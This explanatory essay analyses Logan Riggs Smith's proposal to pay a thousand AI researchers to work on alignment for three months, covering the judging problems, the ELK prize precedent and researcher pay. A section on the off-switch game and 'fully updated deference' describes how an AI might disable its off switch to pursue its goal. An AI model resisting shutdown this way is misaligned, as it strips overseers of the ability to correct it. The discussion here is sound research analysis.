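# Logan Riggs Smith's "Convincing All Capability Researchers": A Proposal to Pay AI Researchers to Try Alignment

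## The post and the offer it makes

Logan Riggs Smith published the short post *Convincing All Capability Researchers* on 8 April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Riggs proposes paying a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. He expects them to make no progress, but hopes that they will discover how hard the problem is and that they and their colleagues will then take it seriously. The post received 120 karma (the forum's tally of readers' votes) and 70 comments.

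Riggs wanted to reach capabilities researchers, whose work makes AI systems more powerful. Many LessWrong readers feared that this work would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, before anyone knew how to align it. They had different "timelines", or estimates of how long it would be until AI matched or exceeded human abilities in general. Someone with long timelines can agree that alignment is hard and still see no reason to work on it now.

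Riggs, who usually publishes without the "Smith", had published another post eight minutes earlier, on language-model tools for alignment research. He later moved into interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and was a joint first author, at the research group EleutherAI, of a 2023 paper with Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a way to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can more easily interpret.

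### The comment behind the offer

Riggs took the offer from an "excellent comment", which he credits in his opening line. He adds that the author's name "is not relevant", a pun on the commenter's user name, Not Relevant. The commenter can be identified because they told other readers of the thread about a post they had just written, which called on the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm about AI. *Reshaping the AI Industry* (2022), Thane Ruthenis's survey of ways to change the field, links to that post and credits it to Not Relevant.

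The comment was on a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. At the start of April 2022 Yudkowsky had announced, partly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He was serious in thinking that humanity's chance of surviving AGI was close to zero, and he urged people to work on improving the odds regardless.

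Not Relevant agreed that alignment was hard but did not see how anyone got from "hard" to a chance of success below 1%. By their count, fewer than 500 people had ever worked on the problem. If research breakthroughs come from rare outliers and so few people have tried, then getting more people to try should help a good deal.

The rest of Not Relevant's comment is mostly about politics. Training an AGI would probably take a great many specialised chips, and the factories that make them are under American or Chinese military protection. Not Relevant reasoned that if both governments believed large training runs had a 10% chance of ending the world, they would stop them. The halt might last a decade, though probably not two, and alignment researchers could use the time. Politicians and officials would defer to technical experts on a question like the difficulty of alignment, so convincing this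 small group would be most of the work of convincing the governments.

The commenter Not Relevant observed that whole industries sell social influence and that alignment was not short of funds. They expected about $5 billion from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt seven months later. They thought billionaires worried about their children's future might give far more once scientists told them the danger was real. Their offer to the thousand researchers was one example of how to turn money into influence.

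Not Relevant said that all of this assumed the world had until at least 2035, but by the time Riggs posted, they had stopped counting on that. In a follow-up, they wrote that a week of new research had made timelines of 5 to 15 years the most plausible, and that the same measures were still worth taking but had to go much faster. About an hour and a half before Riggs's post, Not Relevant published *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), in which they put the chance that extremely dangerous systems were only three to seven years away at more than 30%. Two days later they withdrew the call for an alarm, calling the post "rash and ill-conceived", but stood by their claims about the probability of roughly human-level AI. Riggs was therefore taking up a slow plan from someone who had just come to doubt there was time for it. He addresses this problem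 briefly, saying that social norms sometimes shift within a year.

### The terms and the cost

Riggs quotes the offer in full. Each of the world's thousand "most respected" AI researchers would get $1 million for three months of work on alignment, with an extra $100 million for "a solution alignment researchers can't shoot down". Not Relevant predicted that everyone would accept except perhaps 20 people in industry whose salaries were already enormous. The participants would probably make no progress, but afterwards they would be much more likely to say, if asked, that alignment was a real unsolved problem. Neither Riggs nor Not Relevant offers evidence for these predictions.

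The basic sum is simple:

1,000 researchers × $1 million = $1 billion

Not Relevant's price of $1 billion leaves out the prize, and it is unclear how many prizes there are. In the quoted text, the extra $100 million depends on whether "they" can propose a solution, which could mean the group or any one of its members. In Riggs's paraphrase, a solution earns the money, which fits a payment for each solution. A single prize would bring the total to $1.1 billion. If every winner collected $100 million, ten winners would bring it to $2 billion and a thousand to $101 billion. Nobody involved expected even one winner, but the rule would still affect how people worked, because a researcher competing for a single prize of that size has a strong reason to keep good ideas private.

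The funder would spend a billion dollars on 3,000 months of work, or 250 researcher-years at $4 million each, which is terrible value as a way to buy research. The offer would also use up a fifth of what Not Relevant expected the field's two main funders to spend. But it would at least triple the number of people who had ever worked on alignment, if only for one season.

The figure of a thousand comes from Not Relevant, but it is consistent with Riggs's own estimate. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Riggs estimated that a few companies and top universities accounted for 80% of progress in AI capabilities, and that fewer than 1,000 people were advancing general capabilities. If he was right, one offer could in principle cover the whole group, which makes the "All" in his title more realistic than it sounds. He also thought it worth convincing the tens of thousands of researchers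 below that level to build a movement, though they would only hear about the offer rather than receive it.

### Paying for failure

The usual objection to paying outsiders large sums for alignment work is that they would produce nothing good, mostly because the problem is so hard to specify. Riggs accepts this prediction but counts it in the proposal's favor: "This is a feature, not a bug." He wants people to be able to say that the thousand smartest people in AI each took a million dollars, with a hundred million more on offer, and could not make progress in three months.

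Riggs's source, Not Relevant, was thinking about the participants, who would answer a question differently after their three months. Riggs is thinking at least as much about the rest of the field, who would only hear about the result. Persuading participants depends on their making an honest attempt, while persuading everyone else depends on their believing that a thousand strangers did so.

Two commenters on the post disagreed about which part of the proposal was new. One thought it was paying people to do research "in order to change their mind", since existing grants, as far as this commenter knew, went to people who already thought alignment difficult and important. That aim would explain why the offer pays researchers more than they would otherwise earn, is short enough not to derail a career, and ends with a prize for anyone who thinks the problem is easy. Ordinary research grants lack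 these features because they don't need to attract sceptics. The other commenter thought the scale was new. In this commenter's view, funders were already hiring a few more people at a time, but only a large number of unconvinced researchers could show the rest of the world that the problem was hard. Both have a point, but they are describing different programmes, because the first could begin with a handful of people and the second would need many.

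Ruthenis later summarised the idea as a bet with two good outcomes, in which the researchers either solve alignment, which is unlikely, or come to appreciate its difficulty. This is a fair account of the idea's appeal, but it leaves out researchers who fail and conclude something else. Riggs had already considered one such case, in which people take the money, get little done and then complain that nobody had defined the problem.

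### The list of next steps

Much of the post is a to-do list, but its cheapest suggestion comes before the list. Riggs wonders whether a mass failure would do much to convince people at the major AI laboratories, and suggests asking them beforehand whether they would change their minds if a thousand researchers made no progress in three months. People are not always good at predicting their own reactions, so a "yes" would prove little. But a series of firm "no" answers could save a billion dollars, and getting them would take only a few dozen conversations.

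Riggs admits that he uses "can't shoot down" because there is no agreed framework for saying what a solution to alignment is. He wants to give the researchers a more exactly specified problem, modeled on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), a narrowly stated alignment problem about getting an AI to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered a prize for ELK earlier in 2022, and Riggs wishes there were more problems like it.

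Not Relevant had also drawn on ELK, in a passage that Riggs does not quote. They thought ELK had done a lot to build agreement that one particular part of alignment was hard. They suggested doing the same for every obstacle that MIRI considered so difficult, with prizes of $10 million instead of $50,000 and publicity in the top 200 computer science departments. If the prizes went unclaimed, everyone could see that nobody had an answer. This looks similar to the offer but much cheaper, since a prize costs nothing when everybody fails. However, an unclaimed prize may only mean that nobody tried, and the offer's million-dollar fee pays for evidence that people did.

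Riggs proposes two rough measures for choosing the thousand, citations in machine learning on Google Scholar and a senior place at a leading laboratory. He names DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, Tesla and OpenAI, adds major university groups with a question mark, and includes an entry that reads "Myself and all my friends". The hasty list omits Google's research teams, whose large language model PaLM had come out that same week and was one of the results that had so alarmed Not Relevant. The two measures also select different people. Citations identify famous researchers, whose failure would impress others, but a much-cited professor may never train a large model. The people now building the most powerful systems, whose change of mind would matter most directly, are found through laboratory posts. Riggs does not discuss the difference between the capabilities researchers in his title and the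 respected researchers in his offer.

Smith calls the question of how to convince the Chinese Communist Party and the researchers it backs a "blank spot in my map", and he asks anyone who knows more to get in touch. The gap deserves more than the single sentence he gives it, because Not Relevant's plan for controlling chips depended on both governments. Not Relevant at least suggested that, since China's leadership is full of engineers, convincing enough experts inside the country might convince the party. A programme that persuaded only researchers in California and London would leave half of that plan undone.

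Finally, Riggs wants an organisation, perhaps a company, with competent people to write the specification, choose and approach the researchers, keep in touch with them during the three months and review their work. He thinks independent researchers and existing groups could do the reviewing. He also likes one-to-one calls, because anyone who pays a researcher a million dollars can reasonably expect some of their time. Half an hour a week with each participant would add up to 500 hours a week, or full-time work for about a dozen people who know alignment well enough to argue about it with the best-known names in AI. The field had few such people to spare in 2022, and their salaries would come on top of the billion dollars.

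The post ends with brief notes on timelines and on the danger that the offer might encourage more people to race towards AGI. It is a sketch that takes about three minutes to read, with no budget, no named judges and no draft of the problem that the researchers would receive. The user Not Relevant believed they could find a competent person the money, at least to start on a moderate scale, and Riggs invited possible donors to message him. Nobody appears to have carried out the offer at any scale, or to have put Riggs's preliminary question to laboratory staff. Nobody mentioned a trial in the long discussion under the post, and Ruthenis, in his survey seven weeks later, listed the idea as something that Riggs "suggests".

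## Whether failing at alignment would change researchers' minds

Without a trial, the case for the offer assumes that researchers would work on alignment for three months, fail, accept that they had failed, blame the difficulty of the problem, and tell their colleagues so. Commenters on Riggs's post saw problems with most of these steps.

Researchers seem fairly likely to try alignment and fail, but it is much less certain that failing would change their minds. Some participants would make little effort, because the fee doesn't depend on it. But anyone who thinks alignment is easy should also think the $100 million is within reach, so the people whose failure would be most informative have a reason to try. No one in the discussion predicted a real solution within three months.

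### What a failure would be evidence of

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is very hard, meaning that a three-month attempt is certain to fail. How far a failure should raise that figure depends on what the researcher believes about the other 70%. If *f* is the chance of failing when alignment is not "very hard", Bayes' rule gives:

P(very hard, given failure) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × *f*)

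The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any survey.

| The researcher's alternative to "very hard" | Chance of failing in three months | Belief in "very hard" after failing |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 20% | 68% |
| Alignment is solvable in a few years | 95% | 31% |
| Nobody can work on alignment until AGI's form is known | 100% | 30% |

Failing at alignment for three months would teach a lot to a researcher who thought the problem was easy, but almost nothing to one who expected it to take a few years. The second expectation is probably closer to how most scientists see an open problem in someone else's field. One commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* feared that participants might conclude, perhaps before they had begun, that three months was too short but about two years would be enough, or that they had most of the answer and only the easy parts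 remained.

Riggs could answer that a thousand people would have failed, not one. That would rule out the excuse that the funder picked the wrong person, but the thousandth failure would add little to the first as evidence against the "few years" view, because the attempts would not be independent. If the work takes a few years, it takes a few years for everybody. If the attempts were independent and each had a 5% chance of success, a thousand failures would be practically impossible (about 5 chances in 10²³), and anyone who saw them would have to give up the "few years" view.

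Researchers could also find alignment hard without finding it alarming. Another commenter thought alignment had no clear-cut resolution and would be an incremental process, like research on cybersecurity. Someone with this view would not expect anybody to solve alignment in three months, or ever, and could watch a thousand people fail without becoming more worried.

### When participants think they have succeeded

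All of this assumes that the researchers know they have failed. The first commenter to raise the judging problem expected an outcome in which "1000 researchers all come up with reasons they think they've solved alignment" without having understood what was supposed to be hard. The commenter called this the main obstacle to the plan, but thought the organisers might be able to overcome it.

A second commenter imagined how the argument would go. The researcher says the judge can't prove that the proposal won't work, and the judge says the researcher can't prove that it will. They then argue about whether AGI is dangerous by default. The judge asks for more detail, and the researcher replies that nobody can supply it because AGI doesn't exist yet. If most of the field then sides with the researcher, the offer backfires, and people dismiss alignment as already solved.

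Colleagues who only hear about the result could reasonably doubt that the competition was ever winnable. The judges would be alignment researchers, whose field gains money and standing if everyone fails, and Riggs's post says the funder wants participants to fail.

These worries would matter less if experts usually agreed about which proposals had failed, but the commenters gave two examples where they did not. One was iterated distillation and amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. In this method, a person works with several copies of an AI assistant to answer questions that neither the person nor a single assistant could answer alone. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole team, and repeat the process with the better assistant. Christiano was once optimistic that this could lead to safe AGI, and Yudkowsky was not. They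 never resolved their disagreement, although both knew the subject about as well as anyone.

### The off switch

The other example is easier to examine because it began as a mathematical result. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed making the AI uncertain about its goal. Their robot wants whatever the human wants, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering some action and has three options:

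- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which is worth zero;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows what they want will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 5 on average. The robot leaves the switch alone because doing so serves its own goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

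The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human in this example pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would act instead. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch.

Yudkowsky's reply is called "the problem of fully updated deference". The robot defers only because the human knows something it doesn't. But it could also refuse to be switched off, study people until it has learned everything it can about what they want, and then act, which would serve its own goal better than being switched off. Once it has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to defer, and a capable AI would foresee this and protect itself from the start.

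This would be harmless if the robot ended up with the right goal. However, its designers had to write the rule it uses to work out people's goals from their behaviour. If they got the rule wrong, the robot will settle on a wrong goal and won't let them fix it. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an AI that is sure people want a universe full of paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. Once people tell it that their favourite colour is red, it no longer needs anything from them.

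Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves list as an important limitation that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources, they note, might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. So both sides can accept the theorem and agree about where it stops applying, but still disagree about whether the proposal has been refuted. The commenter who brought up the case reported that Yudkowsky thought he had refuted it, and that Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, told the commenter he disagreed.

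Six months later, Russell and Yudkowsky answered each other in the same blog post. Russell said that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out every other goal in advance. He added that even if they had wrongly excluded the true goal but left in one that differed by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they wanted. Yudkowsky answered that any rule people now know how to state would settle on a goal far from human values. He said a perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but that AI still wouldn't let anyone do so. The blogger thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of what people want that couldn't be corrected, and didn't take a side.

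Researchers are still working out when the original result holds. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI may have a reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each of them sees only part of the situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still treats the result as a viable argument, subject to a list of conditions. If a participant had submitted this proposal, $100 million could have depended on whether the judge agreed with Russell or with Yudkowsky.

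The commenter concluded that the field needed significant advances before it could convince outsiders that their own solutions don't work. If anything, this understates the difficulty, because Russell is an insider who founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley.

### Narrower problems and better judges

The obvious fix is to ask a smaller question. Riggs wanted to use ELK as a model, and *Consider trying the ELK contest* describes the story it starts from. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers want to train it to tell them truthfully whether a robber has taken the diamond. The robber, or the AI, may have tampered with the cameras. The AI would do just as well in training by saying whatever a person watching the video would believe as by telling the truth.

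The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* turned "can't shoot down" into something close to a rule. The organisers published a list of counterexamples, situations in which known methods would fail. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived the whole list, so that the organisers needed a new counterexample to break it. The top prize was $50,000. Entrants could also submit a rough outline, and the organisers would tell them whether it was likely to qualify if they had time.

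An entrant can win a prize and then see from a new counterexample that the problem is still unsolved, which is roughly the experience Riggs wanted a thousand researchers to have. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals. It paid 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, and the organisers described new counterexamples to the main families of winning ideas.

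The ELK contest is only partly encouraging as a precedent for the offer. The organisers admitted that they made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and they had no time to correct their mistakes. They had 197 entries and a top award of $20,000. The offer could bring a thousand entries, each backed by three months of a prominent researcher's work, with 5,000 times as much money at stake. The ELK entrants had also chosen to enter, and many needed no persuading. Those listed beside the winning strategies include Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, and Thane Ruthenis, who later surveyed Riggs's idea. The organisers did not report whether the contest had changed anyone's mind about how hard alignment is.

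In an earlier post, *Some (potentially) fundable AI Safety Ideas*, Riggs had proposed a bounty for more problems of this kind, posed as questions that are easy to state and capture a core difficulty of alignment. He thought that generating more of them would be worth over $50,000, and that academics and groups of students could then work on them every year for large prizes. He acknowledged that the bounty might produce nothing, because such questions are very hard to write, or might produce questions still too obscure for outsiders. He also pointed out that whoever ran it would have to convince funders that they could tell important questions from unimportant ones. Someone would therefore still have to judge, but at an earlier stage. Researchers could also reply that even a perfectly stated problem doesn't need to be solved to prevent a catastrophe, as a commenter on the later post observed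 about ELK.

Another suggestion was a series of interpretability challenges with bronze, silver and gold awards. Researchers might reach bronze within a couple of years, while gold would require reliably detecting an AI that was trying to deceive them. These challenges are easier to specify than "solve alignment", and a researcher stuck at bronze could see how far away gold was. But even bronze is meant to take far longer than the offer's three months.

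Other commenters suggested changes to the judging. One wanted a panel whose majority vote would be final. To make this fair, the panel would discuss research directions with participants before and during the three months and tell them what would count as progress. A final vote would settle who gets the money, but it would not convince the losers that they had failed. The commenter who had first raised the judging problem doubted that a panel's reputation would be enough to persuade a thousand researchers who did not share its way of thinking. The same doubt applied to a rule that Yudkowsky and Christiano must both approve a winner. That rule would also be odd for the amplification proposal, because Christiano would be judging his own work.

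A third commenter therefore wanted people who are "much harder to dismiss" to make the final decisions, with Yudkowsky and Christiano only advising, and called Stuart Russell an obvious choice. Capabilities researchers would respect Russell's judgment, but he doesn't accept that the off-switch proposal has failed, so appointing him would change which solutions are accepted as well as how many people trust the decisions.

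The same commenter proposed partial credit for solving a significant part of the problem, or for an outline that looked promising even to the most sceptical experts. Participants might then produce some useful research and admit that the rest is hard. But partial credit might also encourage the belief the commenter feared most, that they were making good progress and needed only a little more time. ELK's organisers reduced that risk by answering the winning ideas with new counterexamples, and a larger programme would have to do the same.

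Another idea was to copy the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prizes by offering large sums for progress on parts of alignment, with MIRI as the judge. The person who proposed this thought the most likely effect would be to convince everyone that alignment belongs with P versus NP (the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve) and the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about prime numbers). An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026), and a day later independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs. Unclaimed alignment prizes would persuade fewer people because alignment has no equivalent of those programs.

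### The challenge turned around

One commenter answered Riggs with a parody, "Convincing All Alignment Researchers", which proposes giving the hundred most respected alignment researchers $1 million each to spend three months explaining why AI will be misaligned, with $100 million more for an argument that capabilities researchers can't refute. In the parody, the alignment researchers would probably fail and would then be more likely to say that alignment is not a real problem. The commenter did not expect to meet this challenge, or to change their mind after failing. They predicted the same of Riggs's participants.

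The parody works because in both versions the other side judges whether the researcher succeeded. An alignment researcher who failed to satisfy a panel of sceptics would blame the panel, and a capabilities researcher who failed to satisfy alignment researchers could just as easily do the same.

Another commenter took the parody seriously and thought the exercise would be valuable, since alignment researchers should probably become less confident in arguments that don't survive sceptical scrutiny. The parody's author replied that, in that case, they should become less confident now, because people had been trying to convince sceptics for years and most remained unconvinced. The author was much more willing to conclude that the sceptics were wrong. The two had partly misunderstood each other, as the other commenter had meant that alignment researchers should listen to sceptics and see whether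 they themselves were convinced, rather than whether they could win the sceptics over.

That is a better test for the offer too. A sceptic's refusal to agree is weak evidence about alignment, because people refuse for many reasons. An argument or counterexample that the listener can't answer is stronger evidence, whoever supplies it. By this standard, a participant's three months would be most useful if they ended with an objection that the participant understood and couldn't answer, and a panel's verdict would matter much less.

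### Researchers who think AGI is far away

A participant who came away convinced that alignment is hard might still think it could wait. Riggs had two arguments for such people and wanted to test both in real conversations. The first was about their record of dated predictions. Someone who says AGI is far off could list the ten capabilities it needs and say when each will arrive. Riggs would trust them if they had done this before and been right to within five or ten years, but otherwise he saw little reason for their confidence.

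Later evidence supports this argument. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Eighteen months is much shorter than the ten years Riggs asked about, but on this record, expecting slow progress is a poor reason for a researcher to put off alignment.

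Riggs's second argument is that a 10% chance of dangerous AI arriving within one's own or one's children's lifetime is extremely important. Riggs compares this to boarding a train that has a 10% chance of killing you, which nobody would do. Riggs would stay off the train even if the chance were 0.1%.

One commenter thought this overlooked the people who are hardest to persuade. They accept that AGI will matter to their grandchildren, but believe that useful alignment work has to wait until it is clear what AGI will look like. To them, starting now is like working on the safety of the Boeing 747 before the Wright brothers had flown. Arguments about the stakes don't persuade them, because they already agree that the stakes are high. Failing at alignment wouldn't persuade them either, because they already expect to fail, and as the last row of the table shows, an outcome that someone was sure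 of beforehand can't change their mind.

Riggs answered the worry that his plan was too slow by saying that norms can change within a year. This answer is weak because he declined to give examples and conceded that alignment might be quite different.

By late 2026, belief in long timelines was a smaller obstacle, at least at the top of the field. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, one of the laboratories on Riggs's list, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). Someone who shares that estimate can't easily say it is too early to start on alignment. The comparison with the Wright brothers has also weakened, because researchers can now study capable systems directly.

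But the offer could fail in a new way now that researchers have real systems to work on. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that researchers have definitely seen models learn goals their developers didn't intend, and have begun to find ways of reducing this, but have not yet encountered the reasons to expect the problem to be hard. If that is right, a researcher who took the offer today could fix a real fault in a current model within three months and conclude that alignment is easier than people had said.

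## What the money would do to researchers, employers and the AI race

Researchers would have to accept the money before they could try alignment and fail at it. Not Relevant promised that all of them would accept, apart from about 20 in industry. Judging by pay alone, this was a reasonable guess in 2022. The fee of $1 million for three months works out at $4 million a year. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, top pay in AI had reached $500,000 by 2017, and packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000 around 2023. The offer would have paid someone on $700,000 a year almost six times their usual rate.

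Pay at the leading laboratories has since risen steeply. Epoch AI estimates that a postdoc (an early-career university researcher) earns around $50,000 a year, most researchers at the leading laboratories about $1 million, and a few stars more than $30 million (*The economics of superstar AI researchers*, 2026). OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, 2026). Anthropic spends an average of $106,920 per employee a month (Kabir, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). In China, the best packages reach 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year (ChinaTechNews, *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves*, 2026).

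| Who | Usual pay for three months | The $1 million fee as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | $12,500 | 80 |
| Most researchers at leading laboratories | $250,000 | 4 |
| Average Anthropic employee | $321,000 | 3.1 |
| Average OpenAI employee (stock only) | $375,000 | 2.7 |
| Best-paid specialists in China | $695,000 | 1.4 |
| Star researcher | over $7.5 million | less than 0.14 |

The two company averages cover all staff, so researchers there probably earn more. Most of the field would still gain by accepting the offer. It is a pay cut only for people earning more than $4 million a year, but there are now probably far more than 20 of them.

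Some star researchers earn far more than even the prize. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" team. Axios, in *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025), listed a reported deal of $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, with as much as $100 million in the first year, enough to match the whole alignment prize. Meta also reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called the reports of Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", and much of the pay in such packages is stock that could lose its value.

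In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted (Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025)). By August, Shengjia Zhao, one of ChatGPT's creators, had left OpenAI to lead Meta's new team. But Meta was offering people more money to continue the work they already did, whereas under the proposal they would be paid to stop it.

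Many researchers are also now rich enough not to need a million dollars. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held stock worth about $44 million each on average, and at least 400 early employees were set to be worth $100 million or more, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026). These are gross values, and ordinary employees could sell only 10% of their stock on the first day, but 10% of an average holding was $4.4 million. A million dollars would still change a postdoc's life, but it is least likely to tempt the people who build the most powerful systems, whom Riggs most wanted to convince.

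### Getting three months off

Researchers would also need their employers' permission, or be willing to accept the offer without it. One commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* expected company leaders to be angry that the offer had wrecked their plans, to try hard to discredit whoever made it, and perhaps to threaten to fire anyone who accepted. Another pointed out that companies must fulfil contracts with customers, and that employment contracts probably don't let people take three months off without permission.

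A more combative commenter hoped the companies would overreact. If managers forbade their staff to go, the staff would wonder why, since the managers supposedly didn't expect the exercise to change anyone's view. The ban would draw attention to the problem that managers wanted people to ignore. But this seems unlikely to work because, as the commenter who raised the contracts said, most people would see three months' leave as a major concession by the employer, so a refusal would look like ordinary management.

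Later pay arrangements make it more expensive for researchers to defy their employers. Meta's stock grants may take more than the usual four years to pay out in full, and an employee who leaves early may forfeit shares (*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*). A researcher who lost their job over the offer could lose many times the fee. Employers also have more to protect, because top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that rival companies haven't run, as Epoch AI notes. A laboratory would be unlikely to want them to spend three months discussing AI with outside judges and competitors' staff.

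One suggestion was to spread the leave over two years, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time. A laboratory with 40 people on the list would lose about five at once. Only 125 people would be working on alignment in any quarter, so spending half an hour a week with each would take about 63 hours a week, or roughly two full-time staff instead of a dozen. Later groups could build on earlier groups' progress or see how they had failed. However, the full result would take two years to arrive, and the plan's originator already feared there was too little time. Later groups might also give up early if they had watched several hundred people fail.

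Another commenter wanted to make the deal with the laboratories instead of with individuals, on terms the companies would find exciting. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, suggested that a funder who paid the mathematician Terence Tao $10 million to work on alignment could also give his university $5 million. At that ratio, compensating employers would add $500 million to the cost of Riggs's offer. The money might win over a university, but each employer's share would be too small to matter much to a company that pays one researcher tens of millions a year.

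The idea of a partnership set off an argument about whether the people who run AI laboratories are adversaries. The combative commenter said these people already were, since companies paid them millions to start "enormous fires next to open fuel repositories". The commenter who favoured partnership replied that they personally had not tried nearly hard enough to work with industry leaders to give up yet, and did not think those leaders saw themselves as enemies. In this commenter's view, treating the leaders as enemies would make it harder to talk to them and would be very difficult to undo. The commenter also thought the problem did not lie only with the people running existing AI companies, because markets gave everyone a reason to build them.

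The two commenters moved closer to agreement. The first admitted using moral blame as a stand-in for whether talking would help, and said they had always wanted more outreach to industry. But they insisted that any successful plan would divert people and money from capabilities research and would therefore annoy somebody. They argued that anyone unwilling to annoy the executives of a company like DeepMind could not commit to a plan that might work. The second commenter found this reasonable and said they were also willing to upset people.

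For this offer, cooperation looks like the better starting point, because researchers need a job to go back to. Laboratories have since shown they are willing to support outside alignment research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are among the backers of *The Alignment Project*, an international research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. But a company can fund outsiders much more easily than it can let its own best staff leave for three months. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, who eventually joined Meta, delayed his departure until the company had launched its new models. If he waited for a launch even though he was quitting for good, a researcher who plans to return would probably wait too.

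### A thousand researchers, or fifty, or five

Several commenters wanted a smaller programme. One argued that if the idea was worth trying at all, it was worth trying on a small scale, and that a programme done well with the 50 most influential researchers might achieve more than one done less thoroughly with the top thousand. At $1 million each, 50 researchers would cost $50 million.

Even the commenter who had valued the plan for its scale doubted that the second 500 researchers would be worth more than the first 500. In the same exchange, someone guessed that returns would increase until somewhere between 10 and 100 researchers and then diminish, perhaps with jumps at round numbers that would make the news.

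Nobody gave evidence for this guess, but it is plausible, because researchers would mostly fail for the same reasons and 950 more failures would add little to the first 50. The remaining case for a thousand is that it makes a better headline and might include nearly everyone who matters. But a hundred is also a round number, and most readers would recognise few of the names after the first dozen.

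The smallest proposal, from a commenter, was to start with one to five respected researchers inside the laboratories, paying each $500,000, with a million-dollar bonus. The commenter thought a billion dollars was far too much to risk "unless we're literally repelling an asteroid". Another commenter thought the smaller version was more likely to win funding, and added that applicants normally propose several budgets. The $500,000 fee was generous in 2022, but it is now only twice what most researchers at leading laboratories earn in three months.

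A trial with five people could show whether any employer would agree to the leave and whether participants think differently afterwards. A funder would want to know both before spending a billion dollars. The trial could not show the rest of the field that alignment is hard.

### Racing, retiring and rewarding the wrong work

Riggs worried that the offer would draw more people into a race to build AGI. Anyone explaining why AGI would be dangerous has to say that it would be powerful and that someone might soon build it, and some listeners will take this as a reason to hurry. Riggs left this problem to whoever approached the researchers.

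The risk depends on who receives the offer. Colbourn also called this kind of backfire a significant risk, and the risk is greater under his plan because he wanted to recruit brilliant mathematicians who were not working on AI. Most of Riggs's thousand researchers would already know what AGI might do, and many would already be trying to build it. While they worked on alignment, capabilities research would lose 250 researcher-years, a small delay of the kind Riggs wanted. The greater danger is probably that other people would hear about the offer, learn that somebody is worried enough about AGI to spend a billion dollars, and decide to invest in it.

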